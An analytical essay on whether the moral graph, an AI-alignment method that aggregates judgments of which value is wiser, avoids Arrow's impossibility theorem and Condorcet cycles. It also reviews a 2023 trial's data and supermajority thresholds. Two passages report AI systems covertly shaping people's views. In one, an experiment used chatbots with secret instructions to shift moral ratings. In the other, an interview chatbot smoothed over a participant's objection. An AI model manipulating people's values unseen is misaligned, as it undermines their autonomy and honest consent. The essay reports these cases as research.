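# Can judgments about which value is wiser escape Arrow's impossibility theorem?

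## Arrow's theorem, majority cycles and judgments of wisdom

Arrow's impossibility theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how a group can combine its members' judgments into one collective judgment. The economist Kenneth Arrow set it out in his 1951 book *Social Choice and Individual Values*. He looked for a procedure that turns individual rankings of some options into a single group ranking. He showed that with three or more options, no procedure can meet a short list of conditions, each of which looks mild on its own.

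Most discussions of Arrow's theorem concern elections or economic policy, but it also bears on a newer proposal from AI research. The proposal is to ask many people which of two values is wiser to act on, and to join their answers into a network, called the moral graph, that can guide an AI model. The graph's designers suggest that such judgments may avoid the difficulties Arrow found. Whether they do depends on what patterns of judgment people produce.

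### Three judges and a cycle

Suppose a parent asks for advice about a ten-year-old who spends all his time at the computer and refuses to do his homework. An adviser might aim to instill discipline (D), spark the boy's curiosity (C), or foster a healthy family environment (F). Three hypothetical judges each rank these values from wisest to least wise.

| | Ranking | C or F? | F or D? | D or C? |
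|---|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | C, F, D | C | F | C |
| Second judge | F, D, C | F | F | D |
| Third judge | D, C, F | C | D | D |
| Majority | | C, 2 to 1 | F, 2 to 1 | D, 2 to 1 |

The majority puts curiosity above family environment, family environment above discipline, and discipline above curiosity. These verdicts form a cycle, which appears only when the votes are combined, since each judge's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this pattern in 1785, and it is named after him.

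The cycle lets whoever sets the agenda pick the result if the group decides in two rounds, with the winner of the first comparison facing the remaining value. If the first round is discipline against curiosity, discipline wins and then loses to family environment. If it is curiosity against family environment, curiosity wins and then loses to discipline. If it is family environment against discipline, family environment wins and then loses to curiosity.

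Majority rule, which puts one value above another when more people judge it wiser than judge the reverse, preserves much of the order in individual judgments. Endriss and Grandi (2016) point out in *Graph Aggregation* that it never places A above B and B above A if no individual does so, and that with an odd number of judges who each rank every pair, it always reaches a verdict. But it can lose transitivity, which requires that whenever A stands above B and B above C, A also stands above C. The majority relation among the three judges is not transitive, even though each judge's own ranking is.

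### Arrow's conditions

One might blame majority rule and look for a better procedure. Arrow's theorem closes off most of that search. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives it, there are five conditions:

- Every profile is allowed. A profile is the collection of everyone's individual rankings, and the procedure must give an answer whatever those rankings turn out to be. With three values, and with ties allowed, each judge has 13 possible rankings, so three judges can produce 2,197 profiles.
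- The output is an ordering, which means a ranking from top to bottom, perhaps with ties and never with a cycle.
- If everyone places one option above another, so does the group.
- The group's verdict on a pair depends only on people's judgments about that pair. What they think of a third option makes no difference.
- There is no dictator, meaning no one person whose strict judgments the group's ranking follows in every allowed profile.

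Arrow proved that no procedure meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. With only two, a simple majority vote does. Pairwise majority rule violates only the second condition, as the example of the three judges shows. The Borda count, which awards points for each place in a ranking and adds them up, cannot produce a cycle, but it violates the fourth condition. Suppose three voters rank four options, with four points for first place down to one for last. If one voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, then B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins, although nobody has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.

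The proof of Arrow's theorem applies to judgments about wisdom as well as to preferences, although the difference between them may affect what people are likely to judge. Endriss and Grandi restate the theorem for directed graphs, which are sets of points with arrows between them. Each person supplies a graph, and a rule combines the graphs into one. An arrow could mean "I prefer this", "this argument defeats that one" or "this value is wiser". If the individual graphs have the form of rankings and the combined graph must have it too, the only rules that respect unanimity, add no arrow that nobody drew, and treat each arrow separately are dictatorships.

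Asking less of the output doesn't help much either. Endriss and Grandi also prove that somewhat weaker demands leave only oligarchies, rules under which an arrow appears exactly when every member of some fixed group has drawn it. Each member therefore has a veto. If the group includes everybody, the rule requires unanimity, which is reasonably fair but will leave most contested pairs without a verdict.

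### Giving up "every profile allowed"

The first condition is the one that a claim about wisdom might plausibly relax. Arrow imposed it because someone has to choose the procedure before finding out what people think. If people might think anything, the procedure must handle every possible combination of judgments. But if we know something beforehand about the judgments people can make, the condition is stronger than necessary. Social choice theorists call a limit on which profiles can occur a domain restriction.

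The gain is large because majority rule already meets nearly all of Arrow's other conditions. It respects unanimity, and it decides each pair by looking only at that pair. So on any set of profiles where it also yields an ordering and nobody is a dictator, it meets four of the conditions that remain once "every profile allowed" is dropped. Avoiding a dictator requires some variety among the profiles, because a dictator in Arrow's sense is just someone who is always on the winning side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a committee of three on which one member, Zelig, copies whoever sits nearest to him. Two of the three then always agree, so the majority always matches Zelig, and he counts as a dictator although he only copies others. If each judge is outvoted in at least one profile in the set, nobody is a dictator.

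A small restriction on the judges' rankings can prevent a majority cycle. Suppose every judge ranks curiosity above discipline. Because each judge's ranking is transitive, anyone who ranks discipline above family environment must also rank curiosity above family environment. So if a majority ranks discipline above family environment, at least as large a majority ranks curiosity above family environment, and the three values cannot form a cycle. The judges can still disagree about where family environment belongs.

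A restriction on preferences prevents majority cycles only if it excludes the profiles that produce them. Arrow's own example of prior knowledge was a society in which people care only about their own consumption. Suppose three such people divide a pie of six slices, and the options are to give them 3, 2 and 1 slices, or 2, 1 and 3, or 1, 3 and 2. The first and second persons prefer the first division to the second, the first and third prefer the second to the third, and the second and third prefer the third to the first. Selfishness therefore still allows a majority cycle, even though it excludes many profiles.

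Much of the older literature restricts which rankings any one person may hold, but allows any combination of those rankings across people. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) defines a domain restriction more broadly, as a set of profiles, so it can also limit how one person's ranking fits with another's. The best-known example is single-peakedness, where the options can be placed on a common line so that each person ranks them lower the further they lie from that person's favourite in either direction. The broader definition suits judgments of wisdom better. It is more plausible that people who rank discipline first will tend to agree with the others about something else than that no sane person could rank it first.

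### Values cards, moral graphs and "wiser than"

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) proposed collecting such judgments in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* They wanted a way to give a language model values that the public would recognise as its own. They observe that words such as "honesty" or "freedom" give a model very little guidance, since two people who both prize honesty may attend to quite different things when they try to be honest. So they define a value by what a person pays attention to when choosing, excluding whatever matters only as a means to some further end. For example, someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and look for a place that allows some intimacy, but only the concern for intimacy reflects a value.

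A values card is a short written statement of this kind, with a title, a one-line summary and a list of things to attend to. A chatbot interviews each participant and drafts the card. Under the card "Igniting Curiosity", for example, the model should spark real curiosity in the user and help the user do the same for others. Its list includes moments when the user's eyes light up, signs of real curiosity, and chances to guide the user towards their passions. A neighbouring card, "Inspiring Discipline", lists examples and role models of discipline, strategies for instilling it, and the sense of achievement from disciplined action.

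In this scheme, a person judges value A wiser than value B in a given context if someone who learns to choose by A no longer needs B there. This can be because A clarifies what was important about B, or because A balances B against other things that matter. The definition is meant to distinguish a gain in wisdom from a mere change of subject. To collect these judgments, Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model write short stories about people who move from one value to another. In the story linking the two cards above, the narrator has relied on routine and willpower and feels worn out, then has a chance conversation about astronomy and reads about it for hours. Participants say whether the narrator became wiser, or that they are not sure.

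The resulting moral graph has values cards as its points, and an arrow runs from a less wise value to a wiser one when a majority agrees on that direction in a stated context. D, C and F come from the graph that 500 Americans produced in a trial of the method, but the three judges are invented. The real participants agreed that curiosity is wiser than discipline when motivation is the issue. They found neither curiosity nor family environment better than the other, and Klingefjord and colleagues class a move from curiosity to family environment as a shift in focus. For these three values, at least, the participants left that pair unranked and so did not produce the invented judges' cycle.

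### What a moral graph requires of majority verdicts

A full ordering may be more than anyone needs. One could instead hope only that the majority verdicts are acyclic, meaning that no chain of them leads back to its start, or that there is a value no majority ranks below another, which the literature calls a weak Condorcet winner. To see the difference, suppose a fourth judge shares the first judge's ranking of curiosity, then family environment, then discipline. Curiosity now ranks above family environment by 3 to 1, and family environment above discipline by 3 to 1, while discipline and curiosity tie at 2 to 2. The majority relation is still not transitive, because transitivity would place curiosity above discipline. But it is acyclic, and curiosity is a weak Condorcet winner.

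An unbeaten value can exist even when there are cycles. Elkind and colleagues give an example with six voters and five options in which two options lose to no other, while the remaining three form a cycle, each beating the next by 4 votes to 2. An unbeaten value can also depend on a single judge. Without the fourth judge, the original cycle returns and curiosity again loses to discipline.

Which of these a moral graph requires depends on its use. Klingefjord and colleagues describe two ways of training a model. In the first, the trainer looks up the highest-ranking value for the context and rates the model's answers by how well they follow it. An unbeaten value is enough for this. In the second, the trainer produces answers for all the values that apply and sorts them into better and worse by the values' positions in the graph. This requires an acyclic relation, because the values can be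 arranged in a line with every arrow pointing upwards, with ties and gaps settled in any way that fits the arrows, if and only if there are no cycles.

Acyclicity also guarantees that every finite set of values drawn from the graph contains at least one that no other value in the set beats, which is useful when people keep extending the graph. Suppose we start at any value in the set and repeatedly move to another that beats the current one. We can never return to an earlier value, so we must eventually stop, and we can only stop at an unbeaten value.

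Full transitivity would be better still, because the graph's designers rank its values with PageRank, an algorithm first built to rank web pages, which passes credit along chains of arrows. If some people judge A wiser than B and others judge D wiser than A, the first group's votes also count towards D. A transitive majority relation would ensure that D also beat B in a direct vote, whereas an acyclic one would ensure only that D did not lose. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they assume some transitivity here and call for more research on it. But demanding a verdict on every pair would be unreasonable, since their graph has 100 arrows among 85 values, which form 3,570 pairs. The sensible target is therefore an acyclic majority relation within each context.

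PageRank always returns a ranking, even when the arrows form a cycle. Like the Borda count, it does this by letting arrows to and from other values affect how two values compare. When applied only to the cycle of C, F and D, it gives all three the same score, so it doesn't help choose among them. The trial's designers left out the arrows of the one small cycle they found.

They acknowledge that their process has "no answer" to cycles. They expect cycles where a question is fundamentally a struggle for power in which one side must lose, and suggest separate models for different users, or a vote. This explanation seems too narrow, because the example of the three judges involves no power struggle, bad faith or even strong feeling. A vote would not help much either, since pairwise voting produced the cycle, and if each judge names only a favourite the result is a three-way tie.

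### More information or fewer profiles

In an appendix, Klingefjord and colleagues quote the economist Amartya Sen, who concluded from Arrow's theorem that social choice needs a broader base of information than people's preferences. Besides votes, their own process records the values behind people's preferences, how those values relate to one another, and the contexts in which they apply. They believe such data can overcome the impasses in social choice theory, but they offer no theorem and say a full exploration is beyond the scope of their paper. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares all three authors with the first, presents the moral graph again and still lists the formal properties of democratic methods for combining values among the open research questions.

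Sen's route, adding information, is a real way out of the theorem. Unlike a domain restriction, it changes what kind of judgment each person reports but still allows them to report anything. Suppose each judge gives every value a grade, from "excellent" down to "poor", and the group ranks values by their median grade. A value's median grade doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the other values, and grades come in a fixed order, so a cycle cannot arise. With an odd number of judges, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. However, the judges must mean roughly the same thing by "excellent". If their standards may differ widely, a closely related impossibility result applies.

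The same holds for measures of how much each person gains or loses. Sen showed that such measures do not help unless they can be compared between people. Roberts (2006) argues in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* that even when both levels and differences of utility can be compared between people, the feasible rules still cannot take account of a range of questions about distribution.

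Under a domain restriction, people still give rankings or pairwise verdicts, but the claim is that certain combinations of them do not occur.

Each arrow in the moral graph is based on how many people did or didn't think that the person in a story became wiser. The calculation doesn't use the stories themselves, the lists on the cards, or any measure of how much wiser one value is than another. It does take context into account, since each arrow belongs to one, and this may resolve some disagreements. For example, the judge who favours discipline may have been thinking of a bored child, and the judge who favours family environment of an unhappy one. But within a single context there is still a set of judges and a set of pairs, so Condorcet's example can recur.

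So as the method stands, its extra information can prevent cycles only by influencing people's judgments. If people who think about what a value is for, and what it leaves out, come to judge in ways that fit together, then the profiles that produce cycles will be rare or absent and majority rule will be adequate. That would be a domain restriction with a psychological cause. The definition of "wiser than" may make this claim about people more plausible, but it cannot establish it for a whole population. The first evidence to consult is how the 500 Americans in the trial answered.

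## The 2023 moral graph trial: how often people agreed on direction

The trial asked Americans about abortion, yet of the 71 pairs of values with enough votes to assess, the organisers dropped only 2 because participants disagreed about which value was wiser. However, a language model chose the pairs and wrote a story in favour of each change, which may have encouraged agreement, and the organisers removed disputed pairs from the graph before they called it coherent.

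The Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group to which Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman belong, ran the trial, and OpenAI paid for it with a grant. The institute set out the plan in *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* in August 2023 and gave the first results in *OpenAI x DFT* that October. The paper by Klingefjord and colleagues followed in 2024. The October report and the paper differ on several details that affect how to read the result.

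### From interviews to 85 values

The institute recruited 500 people through Prolific, an online service that finds research participants, and matched them to the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions that someone might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave properly. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The median participant finished the whole process in 15 minutes.

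Participants first told a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 what ChatGPT should consider when it answers. Some began with a slogan or a rule, and the chatbot then asked them what good thing the rule was meant to protect, when they had made a similar choice, or whom they admired for living that way. It kept returning to what the participant, or the admired person, had paid attention to. Once it had enough material, it drafted a values card that the participant could edit. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants arrived at a card.

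Many people expressed the same value in different words, so a program merged duplicates. It compared each new card with the existing ones, and a language model judged whether any close match expressed the same value. Two cards counted as the same mainly if people following their lists would attend to exactly the same things. If the program found a match, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it represented them. When the institute checked afterwards, 95% felt that the merged card represented them well. This left 85 distinct values.

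### Stories about becoming wiser

A language model found candidate arrows by grouping cards that could plausibly be wiser and less wise versions of each other. It then answered a fixed series of questions about each pair. For discipline and curiosity, it answered that both were really about achievement and personal growth, and that a person moving from discipline to curiosity would have understood that curiosity can drive growth more powerfully than discipline alone. It then explained how each item on the discipline card would change. For instance, role models of discipline became curious people who had achieved great things. It used these answers to write the story of the worn-out narrator who discovers astronomy.

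Each participant read three stories of this kind, alongside the two values cards, and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues chose this format because people who compare two cards without a story may just say which they like more. They liken the stories to deliberative democracy, in which people hear reasons before they vote. They concede that the format is "no guarantee" that participants and designers mean the same thing by "wiser".

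A program picked the three stories whose themes were closest to the participant's own card, so each pair was judged mostly by people who had raised related concerns rather than by a cross-section of the 500. This could have raised agreement, if such people share an outlook that others lack, or lowered it, because someone whose own value is the one the narrator leaves behind has a reason to object.

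Each pair also had few judges. If 500 people judge three stories each, they give 1,500 answers, or about 21 for each of the 71 pairs even if nobody judged any other pair.

### From answers to arrows

According to the paper, participants could answer yes, no or not sure. The October report lists four answers: the change was an increase in wisdom, a decrease, or a move to an unrelated or parallel concern, or the participant was unsure. In the three-answer version, "no" is ambiguous. Someone who thinks discipline and curiosity are equally wise would say no, and so would someone who thinks the narrator has lost something important, but only the second disputes the direction of the arrow. The institute could count opposing votes if it offered four answers, but with three it could do so only if other participants read a story that ran the opposite way.

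The Meaning Alignment Institute describes two tests for a candidate arrow. It discarded an arrow if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way, or if the answers were too scattered, as measured by their entropy. Entropy is the sum of *p* × log₂(1/*p*) over all the answers given, where *p* is the share of people who gave each answer. It is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 2 when people divide equally among four answers. Two invented pairs, each judged by 20 people, show what the second test adds.

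| | Wiser | Less wise | Unrelated | Unsure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.19 |
| Pair 2 | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 1.77 |

Both pairs pass the test for opposing votes, since only one person in each thinks the narrator became less wise. Agreement on direction is also high. Among people who think the narrator's wisdom changed, 15 of 16 in the first pair and 8 of 9 in the second think it increased. But most people see no gain in wisdom in the second pair, and a strict enough limit on entropy would exclude that pair.

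The institute dropped 2 arrows out of 71 because their direction was disputed. It does not state how many others it dropped because the answers were too scattered. The graph could therefore be missing pairs on which many people saw no clear direction, and the count of disputes would not include them.

Neither account specifies how large a "substantial minority" is, how much scatter is too much, or how many votes a pair needed before the institute would consider it. They also omit the votes for and against each arrow. The October report refers readers to the project's code repository, which includes an export of the graph. If that export records individual answers, anyone could calculate how often judges agreed on the direction of each pair. That would be much more informative than the number of arrows that passed, because an arrow with 95% support and one with 70% support may both pass, depending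 on the threshold.

### How PageRank picked the winners

Once the arrows were in place, PageRank ranked the values. The algorithm can be pictured as a person wandering around the graph, who usually follows an arrow from the current value to a wiser one but sometimes jumps to a value picked at random. A value's score is the share of time the wanderer spends there. Suppose there are only three values, with one arrow from B to A and another from A to D. With the customary 15% chance of a random jump, and a jump whenever there is no arrow to follow, B scores 18%, A 34% and D 47%. D scores higher than A, although each has one incoming arrow, because D's arrow comes from a value with a higher score.

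The Meaning Alignment Institute defended passing credit along in this way by arguing that anyone who judges another person's value wiser than their own has in effect endorsed that person's judgment on the subject. It thought the method especially fair when the graph has no cycles, and proposed an adjustable setting for how far up the chain to pass credit.

Klingefjord and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the method finds expertise. In 60 of the interviews about abortion, participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These interviews produced 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of them. As the program added more participants' answers, this value rose to the top of the PageRank results but slipped slightly in a ranking by direct votes. This is encouraging, but it concerns one value in one scenario. The arrows that raised its rank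 also came from judgments of the stories, so any bias in the stories would affect the ranking too.

A cycle can make the ranking misleading. The values in the three judges' cycle tie on their own. Adding a fourth value that people judge less wise than curiosity changes the scores to 33% for curiosity, 32% for discipline, 31% for family environment and 4% for the new value. Discipline now ranks above family environment, although two of the three judges consider family environment wiser and nobody has changed their mind. The scores don't show that a cycle caused this, so someone has to check for cycles before running the algorithm.

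The institute originally planned to "aggressively" undo the arrows in any cycle and erase the related votes, so that people could see the method had not settled the question. In the trial, this plan applied only to the one small cycle.

### Figures that do not match

The graph in the paper has 100 arrows, but according to the October report, only 71 potential arrows had enough votes to consider. The institute eliminated 2 of those because people disagreed about their direction, which leaves at most 69. Neither document explains the difference. The institute may have lowered the minimum number of votes, or the paper may count the same pair more than once if it appears in several contexts.

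The paper also says that the designers omitted unresolved conflicts "about 4% of the time", but 2 out of 71 is just under 3%, and the paper does not say what total the 4% refers to. On either figure, open disputes over direction were rare among the pairs that the institute assessed. But nobody can calculate a reliable rate from these figures without knowing how many pairs it assessed, or how many fell short for other reasons.

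A third number, 89%, is not a measure of agreement on direction, though it sounds like one. In the main text of the paper, participants saw their own value in the finished graph with two neighbours, one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the same result differently in an appendix, where they say they asked people with a "less wise" value whether they endorsed the winning value ahead of their own, and 89% did. In their December 2025 paper, Edelman and colleagues say that 89% agreed that both the process and its output were fair.

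These claims are different, because a participant could accept their value's position as an accurate record of other people's votes without agreeing that the neighbouring value is wiser. Only the appendix's version would show that people accepted the direction of an arrow that ran against their own value. The main text describes the survey question in more detail, so its version is probably safer to rely on.

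### What could have raised agreement

The 71 pairs are only about 2% of the 3,570 possible pairs, and they are far from a random sample. Many of the other pairs would be pointless to compare, because their values answer different questions. But the language model selected pairs in which one value seemed a plausible improvement on the other, which favours pairs on which people are likely to agree. The trial therefore provides less evidence about pairs in which each value has something the other lacks.

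Each story also favours one value. The narrator who relies on discipline ends up exhausted but is delighted by astronomy. One could just as easily invent someone who drifted between enthusiasms, finished nothing, and learned astronomy properly only after adopting a daily routine. Readers might well approve of both changes. If so, their answers would show that they recognise a convincing story of personal growth, not which value they think wiser.

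A simple check would give half the participants a story in one direction and the other half a story in the reverse direction. Neither account describes such a comparison, though the October report calls the two eliminated arrows "bidirectional", which may mean that stories about those pairs ran both ways. If few other pairs had stories in both directions, the low rate of dispute would be much weaker evidence that people agreed.

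Still, a slight influence from the stories could not produce this result alone if opinion on most pairs were evenly divided. Suppose 40% of readers agree with whatever story they are given and the rest split equally. Then 70% side with the story and 30% oppose it, and the institute would presumably have treated that 30% as a substantial minority. For only 10% to oppose it, 80% of readers would have to follow the story. A weaker influence would be enough where people already leaned towards the story's conclusion, or where those with doubts answered "unsure" instead of opposing it.

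Participants may also have tended to approve of whatever they read. In a separate step, they saw six cards, drawn from their own scenario and the other two, and picked those that would be wise to apply in their own. They picked 38.2% of the time when the card was written for their own scenario and 38.3% of the time when it was written for another. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. Participants may instead have picked cards that sounded agreeable, regardless of the question, although they did pass over most of them. The same tendency would make them more likely to approve of a story with a happy ending.

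Some disagreement may have disappeared even earlier, during the interviews. Klingefjord and colleagues print the conversation that followed the abortion answer their program rated most ideological. The participant had written that abortion would be murder. After several questions, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said ChatGPT should help users keep to their religious beliefs. She accepted it for Christians only, because encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card would not guide interactions with all users. When she objected again, it told her that the card concerned only ChatGPT's interactions with her. She agreed, "but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value.

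The card as printed contains no such limit, and the institute's stated aim was a single model that would work for people of all ideologies. The process seems here to have turned a real disagreement into a card that most people could accept. We can't tell from one transcript how often this happened, but Klingefjord and colleagues present it as an example of the method working. The institute had already warned in its plan, under the heading "Leading the Witness", that the chatbot might inspire people with cards that did not represent their true position.

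For later evidence on this point, Klingefjord and colleagues used a survey, which showed no correlation between how ideological a participant's first message was and how well they felt the values they submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. People with strong opinions were therefore about as satisfied as everyone else, but the survey doesn't show whether the cards kept the parts of their opinions that others would reject.

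The claim that participants built a coherent graph with only one small cycle applies to the graph after disputed arrows were removed. Removing them is reasonable if an arrow is supposed to represent broad agreement, but it makes the finished graph weaker evidence of people's judgments than their original answers.

Klingefjord and colleagues call susceptibility to model bias an "obvious drawback" of their method and say more work is needed to find out how much a convincing story can sway participants. They suggest replacing the generated stories with real ones from participants' own conversations. These would at least describe changes that somebody went through, though each would still cover only one direction of change.

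The institute's October report sets a stricter standard in a passage about superintelligent AI. The institute hopes such an AI could one day add arrows to the graph for humans to check. According to the report, this requires moral reasoning to be hard to counterfeit, meaning that the AI cannot make arbitrary changes of value sound good. Showing people stories in both directions would test whether GPT-4 could already make such changes sound good in 2023.

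### Can a chatbot shift moral judgments?

A more recent experiment gives some idea of how far AI-written text can shift people's moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral topics. The persuasive chatbot argued for leniency when the participant's rating was above 5 and for strictness when it was below 5.

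| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings moved in whichever direction the chatbot argued, and the change lasted at least two weeks. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants did not notice its influence. The persuasive chatbot had only a weak and inconsistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the wrongdoers.

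The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, which is a weakness of the design because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate something a second time. Ratings in the neutral condition started near the middle, so they had less room to move that way. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this shift as the explanation. The sample was also small and young.

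The moral graph trial put milder pressure on its participants than the chatbot experiment did. They read short stories instead of arguing with a chatbot, and the prompts told GPT-4 to make a change of value plausible, not to overturn a particular person's opinion. In the chatbot experiment, average ratings moved by between half a point and a point and a half, and never crossed the middle of the scale. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that most of the trial's arrows would flip if the stories described the opposite change of value. But it does show that the same people can become stricter about one act and more lenient about another, depending on what a chatbot argues. Such an effect could decide which way the arrow points between two values when opinion is closely divided.

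### Later moral graphs

A larger trial could have addressed some of these doubts. In October 2023 the institute planned a graph covering 100 scenarios instead of 3, with participants from around the world, and estimated that recruiting them and running the models would cost $50,000. The projects that followed relied more on generated data. In *Wise AI*, a funding proposal for the institute's next step, Klingefjord sought money to produce synthetic data, train an open model on it and pay workers to evaluate the model. In his final report on the grant, he wrote only that the money had come from other sources and directed readers to the institute's newsletter.

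The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Research Applications*, an undated list of projects, describes a "large-scale synthetic moral graph" as funded and in progress, and a graph about housing policy in San Francisco as only a proposal. The 2024 paper also mentions a new, larger graph on which the institute was training a model. The institute released a small open model that year. Its training data consisted of synthetic conversations about values, according to the institute's documentation page, *WiseLLama-8B*.

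None of these sources gives figures on how often people agreed about direction. A synthetic graph could not provide such figures if a language model supplied the judgments as well as the stories.

The December 2025 paper by Edelman and colleagues describes the 2023 trial but adds no new votes. It lists as an open question whether the method can capture the values of larger and more diverse populations. Klingefjord and colleagues raised the same doubt in 2024, writing that it remained to be seen how well the interviews would work in countries with very different cultures, such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates.

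## Whether agreement on each pair is enough to prevent cycles

Suppose further research settled the doubts about the stories and confirmed that most people who judge a pair of values agree on which is wiser. The resulting graph would be almost free of cycles if agreement were strong enough and everyone judged every pair. Klingefjord and colleagues say their participants "overwhelmingly converge on the directionality" of the changes they read about, but each person in the trial judged only three pairs, so this agreement does not by itself show that the graph would be almost free of cycles.

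### When strong agreement is enough

If 100 people each compare curiosity, family environment and discipline in all three pairs, the group's verdicts might form a cycle, with curiosity above family environment, family environment above discipline, and discipline above curiosity. If each person's own judgments are free of cycles, each can support at most two of these verdicts, which gives at most 200 votes in total. Giving every verdict 67 supporters would take 201 votes, so at least one verdict must have 66 or fewer.

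The same counting argument applies to longer cycles. A person can support at most *k* − 1 of the *k* arrows in a cycle, so the average support for those arrows cannot exceed (*k* − 1)/*k*. If more than two thirds of all respondents support each arrow in a graph, the graph cannot contain a three-step cycle.

*When to defer to supermajority testimony* (List 2006) proves that this limit is exact. If people are divided into *k* equal groups, and each group rejects a different one of the *k* arrows in a cycle, then all but one group accepts each arrow. For example, with independence (I) as a fourth value, four judges might rank the values C-F-D-I, F-D-I-C, D-I-C-F and I-C-F-D. Curiosity then beats family environment, family environment beats discipline, discipline beats independence and independence beats curiosity, each by 3 votes to 1. So a 75% majority on every arrow does not prevent a four-step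 cycle.

Craven (1971) and Ferejohn and Grether (1974), in *On a class of rational social decision procedures*, showed that verdicts on *k* options cannot form a cycle if each verdict needs more than *n* − *n*/*k* of the *n* voters. Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, proved that the same threshold is needed even to guarantee just one option that no other beats by the required majority.

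| Steps in the cycle | Support on every arrow that rules it out | Out of 500 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | more than 66.7% | 334 |
| 4 | more than 75% | 376 |
| 5 | more than 80% | 401 |
| 10 | more than 90% | 451 |
| 85 | more than 98.8% | 495 |

The last row is for a cycle through every value in the trial's graph. A threshold that rules out cycles of one length also rules out all shorter ones, so the threshold needed depends on the longest cycle the arrows could form.

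The arrows also don't all need the same support, since a few very strong ones can make up for a weak one. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) derives the threshold from a more general theorem in which each question may need a different majority, and only the sum of those majorities matters. In a three-step cycle, support for the arrows cannot add up to more than 200%. If 95% of people judge curiosity wiser than family environment and 90% judge family environment wiser than discipline, at most 15% can judge discipline wiser than curiosity.

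Greenberg also found a case in which the number of options makes no difference. Suppose the options fill a region with *m* dimensions, and nobody likes a blend of two options less than the worse of the two. If an option needs a majority of more than *m*/(*m* + 1) to beat another, at least one option is unbeaten. The required majority is more than two thirds with two dimensions and more than half with one. This would be an attractive result if values differed in only one or two respects. However, it requires every point in the region to be available, and the unbeaten point might lie between two values cards.

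### What a high threshold costs

Goodin and List (2003) point out in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that most supermajority rules favour one option. For example, a president's veto stands unless two thirds of Congress vote to override it. A symmetrical rule requires the same large majority for either option and gives no verdict if neither reaches it. A moral graph needs a symmetrical rule because neither value in a pair should be presumed wiser from the start.

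Goodin and List prove that no rule can give minorities a veto, treat both options alike, and still reach a verdict whenever one option has more votes. A rule that meets the first two conditions will therefore leave some pairs undecided even when one option has more votes. With a 99% threshold, the graph would have no arrow for nearly every pair on which people differ. Klingefjord and colleagues accept some gaps, which they say would make the graph pluralistic and leave the model some discretion, but a graph with mostly gaps would give little guidance.

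Such thresholds guard against the worst possible profile, and a lower one might be enough in practice. In *How likely are Condorcet cycles in supermajorities?*, MacIver (2017) simulated elections by randomly choosing the share of voters who held each possible ranking. With three options, about 6% of elections had a majority cycle. Requiring a 59% majority reduced this to fewer than one in a thousand, and with four options a 57% majority was enough. For more options, MacIver used a mathematical bound and concluded that a 60% threshold would probably prevent cycles. But MacIver warns that no real population is a random draw of this kind.

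Even a threshold that prevents cycles does not make the verdicts transitive. List notes that any threshold short of unanimity can leave a group committed to several claims but not to what follows from them. Suppose 80% of people judge A wiser than B and 80% judge B wiser than C. At least 60% must hold both views, and if their judgments are transitive, they also judge A wiser than C. If 80% also judge C wiser than a fourth value, D, the share guaranteed to judge A wiser than D is only 40%. PageRank passes credit along chains like these. Klingefjord and colleagues say that the transitivity they assume seems to hold for at least one "step", but even strong agreement on each pair gives weaker support for longer chains.

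### A cycle without disagreement

So far, every judge has compared every pair. Suppose instead that each of the three judges in Condorcet's example compares only one pair. The first chooses curiosity over family environment, the second chooses family environment over discipline, and the third chooses discipline over curiosity. No judge has contradicted another, and agreement in direction is 100% on every pair, but the verdicts form a cycle.

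When the same judges answered all three questions, each verdict passed by 2 votes to 1. Here a different judge answered each question, and the judges who would have dissented were not asked. More judges would not help, because replacing each judge with 15 people who think the same way would produce the same cycle, with 15 votes to none on every arrow.

This example is consistent with the two-thirds rule, which counts supporters as a share of all respondents. Each verdict has the support of only one judge in three, so none meets the threshold. In the trial, an arrow that all 15 of its judges agreed on would have the explicit support of 3% of the 500 participants. Agreement in direction is measured only among the people who judged the pair, so it can be 100% on every arrow in a cycle.

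A participant's own consistency helps prevent a three-step cycle only if that participant judges all three pairs in it. Three stories per person are enough for this only if they cover those three pairs, and they are too few to cover any longer cycle.

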